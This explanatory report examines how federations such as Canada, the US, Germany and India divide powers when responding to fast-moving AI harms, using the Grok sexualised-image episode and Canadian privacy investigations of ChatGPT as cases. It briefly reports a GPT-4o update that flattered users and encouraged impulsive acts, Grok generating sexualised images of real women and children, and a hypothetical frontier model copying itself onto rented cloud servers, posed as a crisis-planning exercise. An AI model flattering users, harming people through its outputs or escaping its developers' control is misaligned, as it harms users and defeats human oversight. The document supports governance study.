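# Federalism and split jurisdiction in responding to fast-moving AI harms

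## What makes an AI harm fast-moving, and what is a jurisdictional gap?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the same product reached users in every Canadian province. Several governments had the power to act on it. The federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation in April 2023, and the commissioners of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta, who each enforce their own privacy law, took part. The four published their findings on 6 May 2026, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI innovation meets privacy regulation*. By then, OpenAI had retired the models they examined.

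A federation is a country whose constitution gives both the national government and regional governments powers of their own. Canada, the United States, Germany and India are federations, and all four appear in International IDEA's *Federalism primer*. Their regional governments, called provinces, states or Länder, are known collectively as "constituent units". According to the Forum of Federations' *Comparative observations*, constituent units ordinarily handle areas such as education, health care and public safety, while national governments handle defence and monetary policy. Much of what AI changes in daily life is therefore in areas that constituent units run, although the company behind the system usually offers it to the whole country.

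The closest thing to an agreed definition of AI harm comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four things: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is an "AI hazard", as the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains. An AI harm is the damage itself. Sudden loss of livelihood should also count as an AI harm, since somebody in government has to deal with it. The four categories don't cover people who lawfully lose their jobs to an AI system, unless "harm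 to communities" is read very broadly.

### Why some AI harms move fast

Many AI harms are slow. A screening tool that marks down older job applicants may do its damage over years. The events around Grok in the winter of 2025–26 unfolded faster.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on the social network X that replies to users in public. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's, on 23 and 24 December 2025. Users were soon prompting Grok to produce sexualised versions of photographs of real women and children, and the companies say they became aware of this on 28 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and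 Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, including over 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

Three things made this possible. Distribution was instant, because a new button on a website needs no shipping, shops or local licence, and X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada alone. The product was also the same everywhere, so nobody in Halifax or Vancouver could treat it as a local problem. And copying took almost no effort, because a user only had to type a few words for @Grok to post the result in the public thread.

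AI harms also move fast because companies update their products faster than legislatures pass laws. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a change to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the change three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The same speed lets a company end a harm quickly, if it notices and wants to. It also means that products change while regulators are investigating them, which is why four Canadian regulators ruled in 2026 on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

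### The steps of a public response

Governments go through roughly the same steps in responding to any harm. An authority learns of the harm. Someone must have the legal authority to act and decide to use it. The response may need money, and it needs people to carry it out, such as inspectors, nurses, teachers, police officers or the company's own engineers. The government then reviews whether the measure worked and changes it if it did not. Some of these steps can overlap, but most must wait for the one before, so the delays add up.

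Grok in Canada is a usable test of the scheme, though this paragraph covers only the federal commissioner's work on it. Notice came from news organisations. User reports would have given a poor picture of the scale. By 6 March 2026, X had removed 126 posts based on reports from Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images its separate Grok app had made. The commissioner opened a file on 15 January, about three weeks after the button appeared. To establish legal authority, his office had to show that two American companies had a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, which it did from their users, revenue and data flows. Money was a minor factor. The decision came on 11 June, 147 days after the file was opened.

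The commissioner recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok's image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. They replied that a suspension was not warranted, and he could not compel them because Canada's federal private-sector privacy law gives him no power to issue orders (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, news release on the Grok investigation, 2026). The companies did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits. xAI had already restricted the tool on 8 and 14 January, so the technical limits that did most to slow the flood of images were in place before the federal investigation opened.

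Some researchers would speed up the early steps of a response by fixing them in advance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, for instance through a phone line staffed around the clock, and that the agency then coordinate containment. The proposal assumes that a single agency receives the report. In a federation, it matters a great deal which government receives it and whether that government has the power to act.

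*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests working through imagined cases before a real one arrives. For example, if an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom would that agency consult, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 government capabilities from a list of 65 and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not field the capability in time without preparing beforehand. These are the researchers' own ratings, presented mainly to demonstrate the method. The questions are still useful, and in a federation the answer to each may involve a different government.

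### Three kinds of jurisdictional gap

A jurisdictional gap is a delay or failure to act caused by how a country divides power among its governments. A country with a single government can also take years to act, so the test is whether the same response would have been faster if one government had held all the powers.

In one kind of jurisdictional gap, no one has the power to act. The federal commissioner's position on Grok comes close, because he found that the companies had broken the law but could not order them to stop. However, Parliament could have given him that power and had not, so the gap was in one government's statute. A missing power becomes a federalism problem when one level of government cannot create it because the subject belongs to the other level, which has passed no law.

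A jurisdictional gap can also arise when several governments have the power to act but wait for each other. In October 2026, Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds urged their governments to adopt or update laws on AI in health care. Any of those fourteen governments could reasonably wait to see what the others do first. The legal scholar William Buzbee calls this situation a "regulatory commons". When many regulators could act on a problem and none has primacy, people who want action do not know whom to press. Their demands scatter, so each regulator hears only some of the complaints and underestimates the problem. Regulators are unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing, and if they do act, they may get little credit and see other governments' choices undo their work. Buzbee expects long periods of neglect, interrupted by bursts of sometimes strict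 regulation after events that the public sees as crises.

In the remaining kind of gap, one government has the power to act and another has the money or the information. For example, a province might be able to pull a faulty diagnostic tool out of its hospitals, while the manufacturer sends its fault reports only to a national agency. Some federations build a version of this split into everyday government. *What is federalism*, from the Center for the Study of Federalism, contrasts Germany, where the national level enacts framework laws and the Länder carry them out, with the United States, where each level exercises certain powers on its own. In Germany, a gap can therefore always open between making a decision and carrying it out, though the two levels' daily cooperation may also make it easier to close.

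Regulators with overlapping powers do not always wait for one another. The four Canadian commissioners could each have left ChatGPT to the others, but they ran one investigation together. It took 37 months, compared with five for the federal commissioner's work on Grok, but that comparison is a poor measure of how much cooperation slows an investigation, because the ChatGPT inquiry covered far more ground, from the scraping of training data to the accuracy of answers about named people. The divided power had a clearer effect on the result. All four found that OpenAI had broken the law. The federal commissioner then considered the complaint conditionally resolved by OpenAI's changes, while British Columbia and Alberta, whose consent rules differ, declared it unresolved, and Québec reached different conclusions on different issues, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's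 *Backgrounder*.

### First action and full coverage

Defenders of federalism say it encourages experiments, while critics complain of delay, overlap and confusion over who is responsible. The Forum of Federations' *What is Federalism?* lists all of these. Both sides can be right about the same event because they are measuring different things. Time to first action is how long it takes for any government in the federation to act on a harm. Time to full coverage is how long it takes until everyone in the federation is protected. Both depend on what counts as acting. For example, Canada's federal commissioner opened a file 23 days after the "Edit Image" button arrived and issued a finding 170 days after it arrived.

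An example with invented numbers shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a harm appears everywhere on the same day, and each constituent unit takes 60 days on average to act, independently of the rest. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, so a government that has not yet acted has the same chance of acting the next day however long it has waited.

With *n* units yet to act, the first does so after 60/*n* days on average. The next takes a further 60/(*n* − 1) days, and so on until the last remaining unit, which takes another 60. The average time until all have acted is therefore 60 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*) days. The rows below use the number of provinces in Canada, Länder in Germany, and states in India and the United States, excluding territories.

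| Constituent units | First unit acts (days) | Last unit acts (days) | Full coverage if the national government can also act (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 176 | 55 |
| 16 | 4 | 203 | 56 |
| 28 | 2 | 236 | 58 |
| 50 | 1 | 270 | 59 |

When there are more units, the first action comes sooner and full coverage takes longer. With 50 units, half have acted by about day 41, but full coverage takes 270 days, roughly 137 of which are spent waiting for the last five units.

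The right-hand column adds a national government that also takes 60 days on average to act, but whose action protects the whole country at once. Coverage is complete when either the national government or the last unit acts, whichever comes first, which takes 60 × *n*/(*n* + 1) days on average. This is much faster, entirely because there is a second route that reaches everybody, but it requires the national government to have the power to act.

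Real governments cannot act on the first day, because the steps of a response take time even when everyone hurries. The simple model therefore overestimates how quickly the first government acts. State guidance on AI in American schools gives a rough measure of the error. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, found that 35 states had issued such guidance by the end of August 2026, some 45 months after ChatGPT's release. If the states' delays were independent and exponentially distributed, that share would imply a mean delay of about 37 months, and the first of the fifty states should have acted within about three weeks. Oregon, the earliest on record, took nine months.

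Governments also copy each other, contrary to the assumption of independence. Memon and colleagues counted 61 citations from one state's guidance to another's, concentrated on a few early states such as Oregon and Washington. Some states also reproduced model text from a nonprofit, TeachAI, almost word for word. Copying should shorten the long tail because the last states can adapt existing guidance, but it also repeats the early texts' omissions.

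Some governments never act. Fifteen states had no guidance when the researchers stopped counting, and if even one of them never issues any, coverage will never be complete. The guidance is also only advisory, so a state can publish it without changing what happens in many classrooms.

If Buzbee is right, the 60-day average is doubtful, because it would grow with the number of governments that might act. If it grew in proportion to that number, the first of fifty governments would act no sooner than a single government would on its own.

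Finally, the company may respond to the first government that acts by changing its product everywhere, which protects people in all jurisdictions at almost the same time. X did this only in part with its chatbot Grok. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reported that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot and that California opened an investigation on the day X announced new limits. One limit stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and it applied to all users. The other, which DW quoted from the same statement, blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A company that can sort its users by location can therefore give each place only the protection its law requires, leaving people elsewhere without that protection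 until their own government acts.

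## Who is responsible for work, health, schools and police in each federation?

Whether a national government can act on an AI harm depends largely on the field in which the harm appears. Canada's Parliament can outlaw a dangerous medical device, but it cannot write the rules for using a chatbot in a Halifax classroom. The table shows who holds the main powers over four fields, with the constitutional provision for each. An exclusive power lets only one level of government make law on a subject. A concurrent power ("both" in the table) lets both levels make law, and a separate rule decides which law prevails if they conflict.

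| | Work | Health | Schools | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Provinces, s. 92(13); national for unemployment insurance, s. 91(2A) | Provinces for hospitals, s. 92(7); national for quarantine, s. 91(11) | Provinces, s. 93 | Provinces, s. 92(14); national for criminal law, s. 91(27) |
| United States | Both: commerce power, Art. I(8), and Tenth Amendment | States, Tenth Amendment; national through commerce and spending, Art. I(8) | States, Tenth Amendment; national through spending, Art. I(8) | States, Tenth Amendment; national for crimes tied to a listed power, Art. I(8) |
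| Germany | National law, Art. 74(1) no. 12; Länder carry out much of it, Art. 83 | National law on medical products and infectious disease, Art. 74(1) no. 19; Länder plan hospitals, Arts. 30 and 70 | Länder, Arts. 30 and 70 | Länder, Arts. 30 and 70; national for criminal law, Art. 74(1) no. 1 |
| India | Both, List III, entries 22–24 | States, List II, entry 6 | Both, List III, entry 25 | States, List II, entry 2; both for criminal law, List III, entry 1 |

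These are the ordinary rules. In an emergency, some national governments gain wider powers.

### Canada

Sections 91 and 92 of the Constitution Act, 1867 list the subjects that belong to Parliament and to the provinces, and section 93 gives education to the provinces. Only agriculture, immigration and old age pensions are expressly concurrent (Government of Canada, *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*). Neither list mentions labour, and health appears only in parts, such as hospitals and quarantine. Brideau and Brosseau (2019) explain in *The Distribution of Legislative Powers*, a guide for Canadian parliamentarians, that the lists are nonetheless treated as complete. Courts must therefore assign each new subject to an existing heading.

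Canadian courts put labour under "property and civil rights", a provincial power. The leading case is *Toronto Electric Commissioners v. Snider* (1925), decided by the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court. Parliament makes labour law only for industries it regulates, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Briefing package for the Deputy minister of Labour* (2026) counts about 1 million employees in these sectors, or 5.6% of the workforce. If AI replaced call-centre staff, federal dismissal rules would apply to those at a bank and provincial rules to those at a retailer.

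Unemployment insurance was once provincial too, and moving it to federal control took years. Parliament passed a national scheme in 1935, during the Depression, and the Privy Council struck it down in 1937. The Privy Council's *Attorney-general Of Canada v. Attorney-general Of Ontario And Ors* sets out one argument for the scheme, that the contributions were a tax and Parliament could spend tax money as it chose. The judges replied that raising the money did not entitle Parliament to regulate insurance, a matter of civil rights. The provinces then agreed to give up the power, and the UK Parliament's *Constitution Act, 1940* added unemployment insurance to section 91 on 10 July 1940. By then wartime hiring was already bringing unemployment down. Until the amendment, the government willing to pay for a national scheme had no power to create one. That jurisdictional gap is now closed, so a national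 benefit could reach people who lose their jobs to AI in every province, even though the provinces still write most of the rules on layoffs.

Canada's provinces run hospitals and license doctors. Parliament uses its criminal law power, the basis of the Food and Drugs Act, to ban or control dangerous products. It also uses conditional funding, under which provinces must meet the criteria of the Canada Health Act to receive their full federal transfer. In policing, Parliament writes the criminal law, and the provinces investigate and prosecute most offences under it.

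When a valid federal law and a valid provincial law conflict, the federal law prevails and the provincial one stops operating to the extent of the conflict. Canadians call this paramountcy, and Americans call it preemption. Under *Alberta v. Moloney* (2015), a conflict exists if nobody can obey both laws, or if the provincial law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. In that case, Alberta had refused to return a bankrupt man's driving licence until he paid a debt from a car accident. Federal bankruptcy law had released him from the debt, so the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the province.

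In Canada, federal and provincial laws do not conflict merely because they overlap. The Centre for Constitutional Studies explains that in *Multiple Access v. McCutcheon* (1982), federal and Ontario laws against insider trading covered the same conduct, and both stood. In 2005 the Supreme Court also let Saskatchewan ban tobacco displays that federal law allowed, because a shopkeeper could obey both laws by putting the cigarettes away. Federal rules in Canada therefore often set a minimum that provinces may exceed (a floor) rather than a limit they may not (a ceiling).

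A separate doctrine, interjurisdictional immunity, protects the core of an exclusive power even where federal and provincial laws do not conflict. The Supreme Court applied it unanimously in *Opsis* in May 2025, according to BD&P's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Interjurisdictional Immunity Doctrine to Clarify Division of Powers*. Québec could not apply its private security licensing law to a company running the emergency call centre at Montréal's airport, because aviation is under federal jurisdiction. A province that licensed AI security tools could face the same limit at airports in the province.

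### The United States

Every federal law must rest on at least one of the powers that the Constitution lists for Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* explains. The Tenth Amendment reserves all other powers to the states or the people. States have a general authority, known as the police power, to protect health, safety and welfare. Frazier and Langrée's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* gives professional licensing and law enforcement as examples.

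Most national regulation of business rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce. In 1918, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labour, partly because it invaded the states' powers. The Court overruled that decision in 1941 when it upheld the Fair Labor Standards Act, the national law on minimum wages and hours. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), a reference work prepared for Congress, traces this reversal, which is why the national government and the states now both regulate work.

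The commerce power still has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. It said Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things moving in it, and activities that substantially affect it. It found that carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity. Selling an AI system to customers in fifty states plainly is one, so Congress could set rules for AI companies even where the users are teachers or police officers.

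Congress cannot, however, order those teachers and officers to carry out its programme. *New York v. United States* (1992) barred Congress from ordering a state legislature to pass a law. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to officials, as Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* explains. The federal law in that case required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the rule to a law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. Justice Alito's opinion, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *On this day the Supreme Court reinforces the 10th Amendment*, describes a decision "to withhold from Congress the power to issue orders directly to the States".

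Justice Stevens objected in *Printz* that a national threat might call for a response before federal staff were available, and gave the mass vaccination of children against an epidemic as an example. The majority preferred a fixed rule to weighing such cases one by one. It did not decide whether Congress may require states merely to supply information, which would matter if Congress wanted state hospitals or police to report AI incidents to it.

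Congress therefore has to hire its own staff to carry out its policies, or persuade or pay the states to do it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 the Court held that threatening states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, was coercion. Conditional funding can be effective in health, where the federal sums are large, but it is weaker in schools, where states and local taxpayers provide most of the money.

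Congress can also displace state law, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. A federal law may expressly displace state law, or a court may infer that it does because the two conflict or because federal rules leave no room for state ones. The Fair Labor Standards Act lets states set higher minimum wages, while the federal law on medical devices bars states from adding requirements different from the federal ones. Congress has argued over whether to limit state regulation of AI, and in July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on it from a bill (Hung, 2026).

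### Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, leaves the Länder every power it does not give to the national level (Articles 30 and 70). In practice, the national parliament makes most of the law. Its exclusive powers include telecommunications (Article 73), and its concurrent powers include labour law, criminal law, medical products and measures against infectious disease (Article 74).

Concurrent power works differently in Germany than in Canada. Under Article 72, a Land may legislate on most concurrent subjects only as long as, and to the extent that, the national parliament has not. Berlin capped rents in 2020, but the Federal Constitutional Court declared the cap void in 2021 because national law already regulated rents exhaustively. A stricter local rule like the one that survived in Saskatchewan can therefore fail in Germany even if it doesn't conflict with national law. Article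 72 also allows national law on some subjects, including the economy, only where it is needed for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity. Labour law is exempt from that test.

The Länder are mainly responsible for carrying out the law, and Article 83 has them do so in their own right even when the law is national. Under Article 84, the national government can check that they act lawfully, but it can give instructions in individual cases only if a law passed with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of Land governments, allows it. Article 85 covers the few fields where the Länder act on the national government's behalf and must follow its orders. Nuclear safety is one, and in 1990 the Constitutional Court held that North Rhine-Westphalia had to obey an instruction about a reactor even though the Land considered the instruction wrong. AI is not one of these fields.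 The national parliament could create a central agency under Article 87 to supervise AI companies, but that agency would not have inspectors in every town.

In Germany, the Länder both make and carry out the law on schools and ordinary policing. Responsibility for communications is divided between the federation and the Länder. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government from setting up a national television company. It ruled that the federal telecommunications power covered the transmission of programmes, but that their content belonged to the Länder. A chatbot that runs over a network and publishes text could raise questions of both transmission and content.

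EU law takes precedence over national and Land law. The EU's Court of Justice established this primacy in *Costa v. ENEL* (1964), and Article 23 of the Basic Law allows Germany to transfer powers to the Union. The German Constitutional Court accepts this primacy but reserves the right to object when EU bodies exceed their powers or affect the core of the constitution.

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all sixteen German Länder without a vote in any of them. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A German national law could not have set such a rule for schools so easily, because the Länder run the schools. The EU cannot harmonise school systems either, but it based the act mainly on its power over the internal market, so it could regulate the product wherever people use it.

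### India

Article 246 of India's constitution divides lawmaking powers using three lists in the Seventh Schedule. Parliament has exclusive power over the Union List, which includes communications. The states legislate on the State List, which includes police, public health and hospitals. Both may legislate on the Concurrent List, which includes labour, criminal law, drugs and the spread of infectious disease between states. Article 248 gives Parliament power over subjects on none of the lists.

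India's central government gained power over education in 1976, when a constitutional amendment moved the subject from the states' control to the Concurrent List, on which both levels of government can legislate. Police remain with the states. The Central Bureau of Investigation, the national detective agency, normally needs a state's consent to work there unless a high court or the Supreme Court orders an investigation.

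Under Article 254 of India's constitution, Parliament's law prevails over a conflicting state law on a Concurrent List subject, whichever came first. In *M. Karunanidhi v. Union of India* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state law gives way only if the two laws are clearly and directly inconsistent. Even then, the state law can prevail within that state if the President, who acts on the national government's advice, approves it. Approval may be slow or never come. Tamil Nadu's legislature voted in 2021 to exempt the state's medical colleges from a national entrance test, and the chief minister announced in April 2025 that the President had refused approval.

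Article 256 of India's constitution allows the national government to direct a state to comply with Parliament's laws, and Article 258 lets Parliament give duties to state officers, which *Printz* bars Congress from doing in the United States. These powers do not guarantee speed, however. Parliament passed four new labour codes in 2019 and 2020, but they came into force only in November 2025, partly because the states had to draft their own rules for applying them.

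### Why AI fits under no single heading

None of the four constitutions lists AI as a subject. A hospital tool that reads X-rays is a medical product, it processes personal data, and doctors licensed by a province or state use it on patients. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, a guide from a Canadian compliance firm, gives the example of such a tool in an Ontario hospital, which must meet national rules on medical devices, Ontario's rules for public bodies and professional standards. Ontario's legislature passed the law on public bodies in 2024, but its parts on AI still needed regulations in July 2026.

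Different powers reach different parts of the problem:

- Criminal law can ban a use, such as making sexual images of children. It is a national subject in Canada, mostly a state one in the United States, and concurrent in Germany and India.
- Trade powers can set conditions for selling a system across internal borders, but they reach less easily into a school that builds its own.
- Communications law can cover the platform that spreads a fake video, though not necessarily the software that made it.
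- Privacy law can limit the data an AI system collects. It does little about a system that gives dangerous advice without using personal data.
- Product safety law is strong for medical devices and cars, and its fit with a general-purpose chatbot is less clear.

The division of powers limited the reach of Canada's failed AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government introduced it in June 2022 to regulate "high-impact" systems, and based it on federal powers over international and interprovincial trade and over criminal law. *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023) shows how this cautious approach limited the bill, which would have covered suppliers trading across borders but not the federal government's own departments, and could not constitutionally regulate provincial governments. A witness told a House of Commons committee that Parliament would usually have no power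 over a small company in Nova Scotia that adopted an AI system (openparliament.ca).

Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute argued that criminal law might not support a bill that left so much to later regulations, according to *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’* (Macnab, 2023). They proposed relying instead on Parliament's general power over trade or its power over matters of national concern. The general trade power covers schemes that regulate trade as a whole and that the provinces could not enact themselves. The national concern power lets Parliament legislate for the "peace, order, and good government" of the country on a matter that goes beyond the provinces.

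The constitutional lawyer Benoît Pelletier disagreed in Policy Options. A matter of national concern must be single, distinct and indivisible, and he saw AI as a collection of federal and provincial matters. He thought both levels of government could regulate it and would have to cooperate. He considered the bill valid as written.

Much depends on whether the provinces can deal with the problem themselves. In 2021 the Supreme Court accepted a national minimum price on carbon, partly because one province's refusal to act would harm people in the others. That reasoning applies fairly well to a frontier model that could cause damage across the country from one data centre, but poorly to a tool for screening job applicants at a single Winnipeg firm. Pelletier's objection is therefore stronger against a law on all AI than against one confined to frontier models.

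Nobody tested these arguments in court, because the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. According to Etemad, the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a successor. Court rulings on such questions are hard to predict. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on forced genetic testing by five votes to four, and the majority did not agree on its reasons.

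Canadian privacy law avoids one gap that split jurisdiction can leave when a province does not legislate. The federal act on private-sector data applies to commercial activity inside a province until that province has a substantially similar law. Québec, Alberta and British Columbia have such laws. In the other provinces, the federal rules have covered ordinary commercial activity since January 2004. Scassa points out that the AI bill did not copy this design. A new federal privacy bill, introduced in June 2026, would add large financial penalties, according to The Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2026). The federal commissioner could not impose such penalties when xAI declined to suspend Grok's image tool.

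### Division by subject and division by task

Canada and the United States mainly divide power by subject, so the government that makes a law usually enforces it too. Germany mainly divides power by task, with the national government making laws and the Länder enforcing them. Canadian criminal justice is closer to this German pattern. India combines the two approaches, since its states carry out many of the laws that Parliament passes on concurrent subjects.

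When powers are divided by subject, one government can make a decision and send out inspectors without asking any other, which favours a quick first action. Full coverage can be slow, however, when the subject belongs to the states or provinces and no national law can fill in for those that are late to act. In the invented example with an average delay of 60 days, ten provinces needed 176 days to cover everyone, against 55 days if the national government could also act. Classroom rules in Canada fall under the slower case because the national government cannot set them.

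Under division by task, one law can bind the whole country on the same day. But it takes time to negotiate the law, often with the Land governments in the Bundesrat, and then to enforce it through sixteen administrations with different staff and priorities. People in a Land with few inspectors may have a legal right long before anyone enforces it. Uniform law can also be slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its obligations for high-risk systems, postponed in June 2026, apply only from December 2027.

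In his dissent in *Printz*, Justice Breyer pointed out that Germany, Switzerland and the European Union rely on their member governments to carry out central laws, partly because this leaves those governments more independence than a large central bureaucracy would. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that such comparisons did not help in interpreting the American constitution. The arrangement Breyer described does have an advantage in speed, because a national government that can use existing local officials does not have to recruit its own.

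How much the division of responsibility matters depends on the harm. If a company can switch off a dangerous feature from its headquarters, a national regulator needs a legal power and a few skilled staff, which any of the four federations could provide. If the harm occurs in thousands of hospitals, classrooms or police stations, someone has to visit them, and constituent units employ most of the people who could.

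States, provinces and Länder often do not deliver these services themselves. Canadian municipalities have only the powers their provinces delegate to them, as Brideau and Brosseau note, yet many run their own police forces. Toronto's police board has adopted its own policy on AI. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 17,500 state and local police agencies in 2018. In Germany, the Land usually employs the teachers while the town buys the computers. A Land minister could therefore forbid teachers to use a faulty grading tool while the town's contract with the supplier continued.

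## When can a national government take charge, and how has that worked in disasters?

The division of powers over hospitals, schools and police can change in an emergency, and the four federations differ over who can start that change. In the United States and Germany, national help in a disaster normally starts with a request from a governor or a Land. Canada's cabinet must consult the provinces. India's national government can act without asking the states.

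| Law | Who triggers it | Do constituent units have a say? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Emergencies Act: public welfare emergency | Cabinet | Cabinet consults them; if the effects fall mainly in one province, that province must say it cannot cope | 90 days, renewable |
| Canada, Emergencies Act: public order emergency | Cabinet | Cabinet consults them, afterwards if time is short; a province affected alone must say it cannot cope | 30 days, renewable |
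| Canada, Emergencies Act: international or war emergency | Cabinet | Cabinet consults them as far as practicable | 60 days (international) or 120 days (war), renewable |
| US, Stafford Act | President | The governor must ask, unless the matter is mainly a national responsibility | No fixed end |
| US, National Emergencies Act | President | No | One year, renewable |
| US, Defense Production Act | President | No | Congress must renew most of the act every few years |
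| Germany, Basic Law, Art. 35 | A Land, or the national government if the danger spans several Länder | A Land asks for help; the Bundesrat can end a national deployment | Until the danger has passed |
| India, Art. 352 (national emergency) | President | No | One month, then six months at a time with Parliament's approval |
| India, Art. 356 (takeover of a state government) | President | No | Two months, then six months at a time with Parliament's approval, up to three years |
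| India, Art. 360 (financial emergency) | President | No | Two months, then until revoked if Parliament approves |
| India, Disaster Management Act 2005 | National government, by written direction | No | No fixed end |

### Canada's Emergencies Act and the 2022 protests

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other federal law can deal with effectively. The situation must either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceed a province's capacity or authority to handle it, or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. It must also be one of the act's four types of emergency. A public welfare emergency must come from a natural event, a disease, an accident or pollution. A public order emergency must come from "threats to the security of Canada". The *Canadian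 Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985) defines these as espionage and sabotage, secret or deceptive foreign-influenced activity, serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose, and attempts to overthrow the government.

Declaring a public welfare emergency lets cabinet requisition property, make emergency payments and direct qualified people to provide essential services. But provinces and cities keep control of their police in every type of emergency except possibly war, and cabinet must avoid unduly impairing a province's own response.

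Cabinet has used the act once. In late January 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions and the Trudeau government filled downtown Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings at Windsor and Coutts. On 14 February, the eighteenth day of the Ottawa protest, cabinet declared a public order emergency, banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts. *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that a mandatory public inquiry concluded in early 2023 that cabinet had met the legal standard. A Federal Court judge decided in January 2024 that it had not, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously agreed with him. The government has appealed again, to the Supreme Court of Canada. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments into May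 2027 and no hearing date yet.

Much of the appeal judgment concerns when a problem exceeds a province's "capacity or authority". The federal government argued that any emergency crossing provincial borders does, since no province could resolve all of it. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected that argument because provinces can never act outside their borders, so every such emergency would meet the test. It also held that a province that could act but chooses not to has not lost its capacity. In Ottawa the city police were overwhelmed, but the judges pointed out that Ontario could have sent more officers. The police lacked staff, and the emergency orders did not provide any.

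The judges criticized how cabinet had treated the provinces' answers, though they did not give the provinces a veto and accepted that cabinet cannot "sit idly" until every province has made up its mind. Cabinet consulted the provinces only a few hours before the declaration. Most replied that they could cope and that using the act would be divisive, and cabinet's written reasons did not engage with these objections. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported using the act. The national intelligence service had also advised that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada as the law defines it. A senior official asked for another assessment on 14 February, but nobody produced one before cabinet acted.

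The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the federal government accuses the courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026) stresses that ministers were responding to an unprecedented crisis as it unfolded. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by a lawyer who assisted one of the challengers, instead describes a local problem caused by municipal incompetence and prolonged by a reluctant province. The public inquiry saw similar reluctance and called the episode a failure of federalism, but it still found that the legal threshold for using the Act had been met.

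The dispute is largely over whether a province's unwillingness to act can create a national emergency. The appeal court's answer seems to fit the wording of the act better. If it stands, a province that could contain an AI harm but declines to will leave a jurisdictional gap that this act can't close, unless the harm threatens the country's security. Cabinet would also need to explain in writing, within days or hours, why existing laws and provincial staff were not enough.

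### The American laws

The Stafford Act (1988) lets the President declare a "major disaster" or an "emergency". A major disaster is a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An emergency is any occasion when the President decides that states need national help to save lives or protect property, public health and safety. The governor normally has to request either declaration and certify that the state cannot cope alone. The President may declare an emergency without a request where the national government has the main responsibility, as Bill Clinton did after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. The Act pays for help to the states but does not put the President in command of them.

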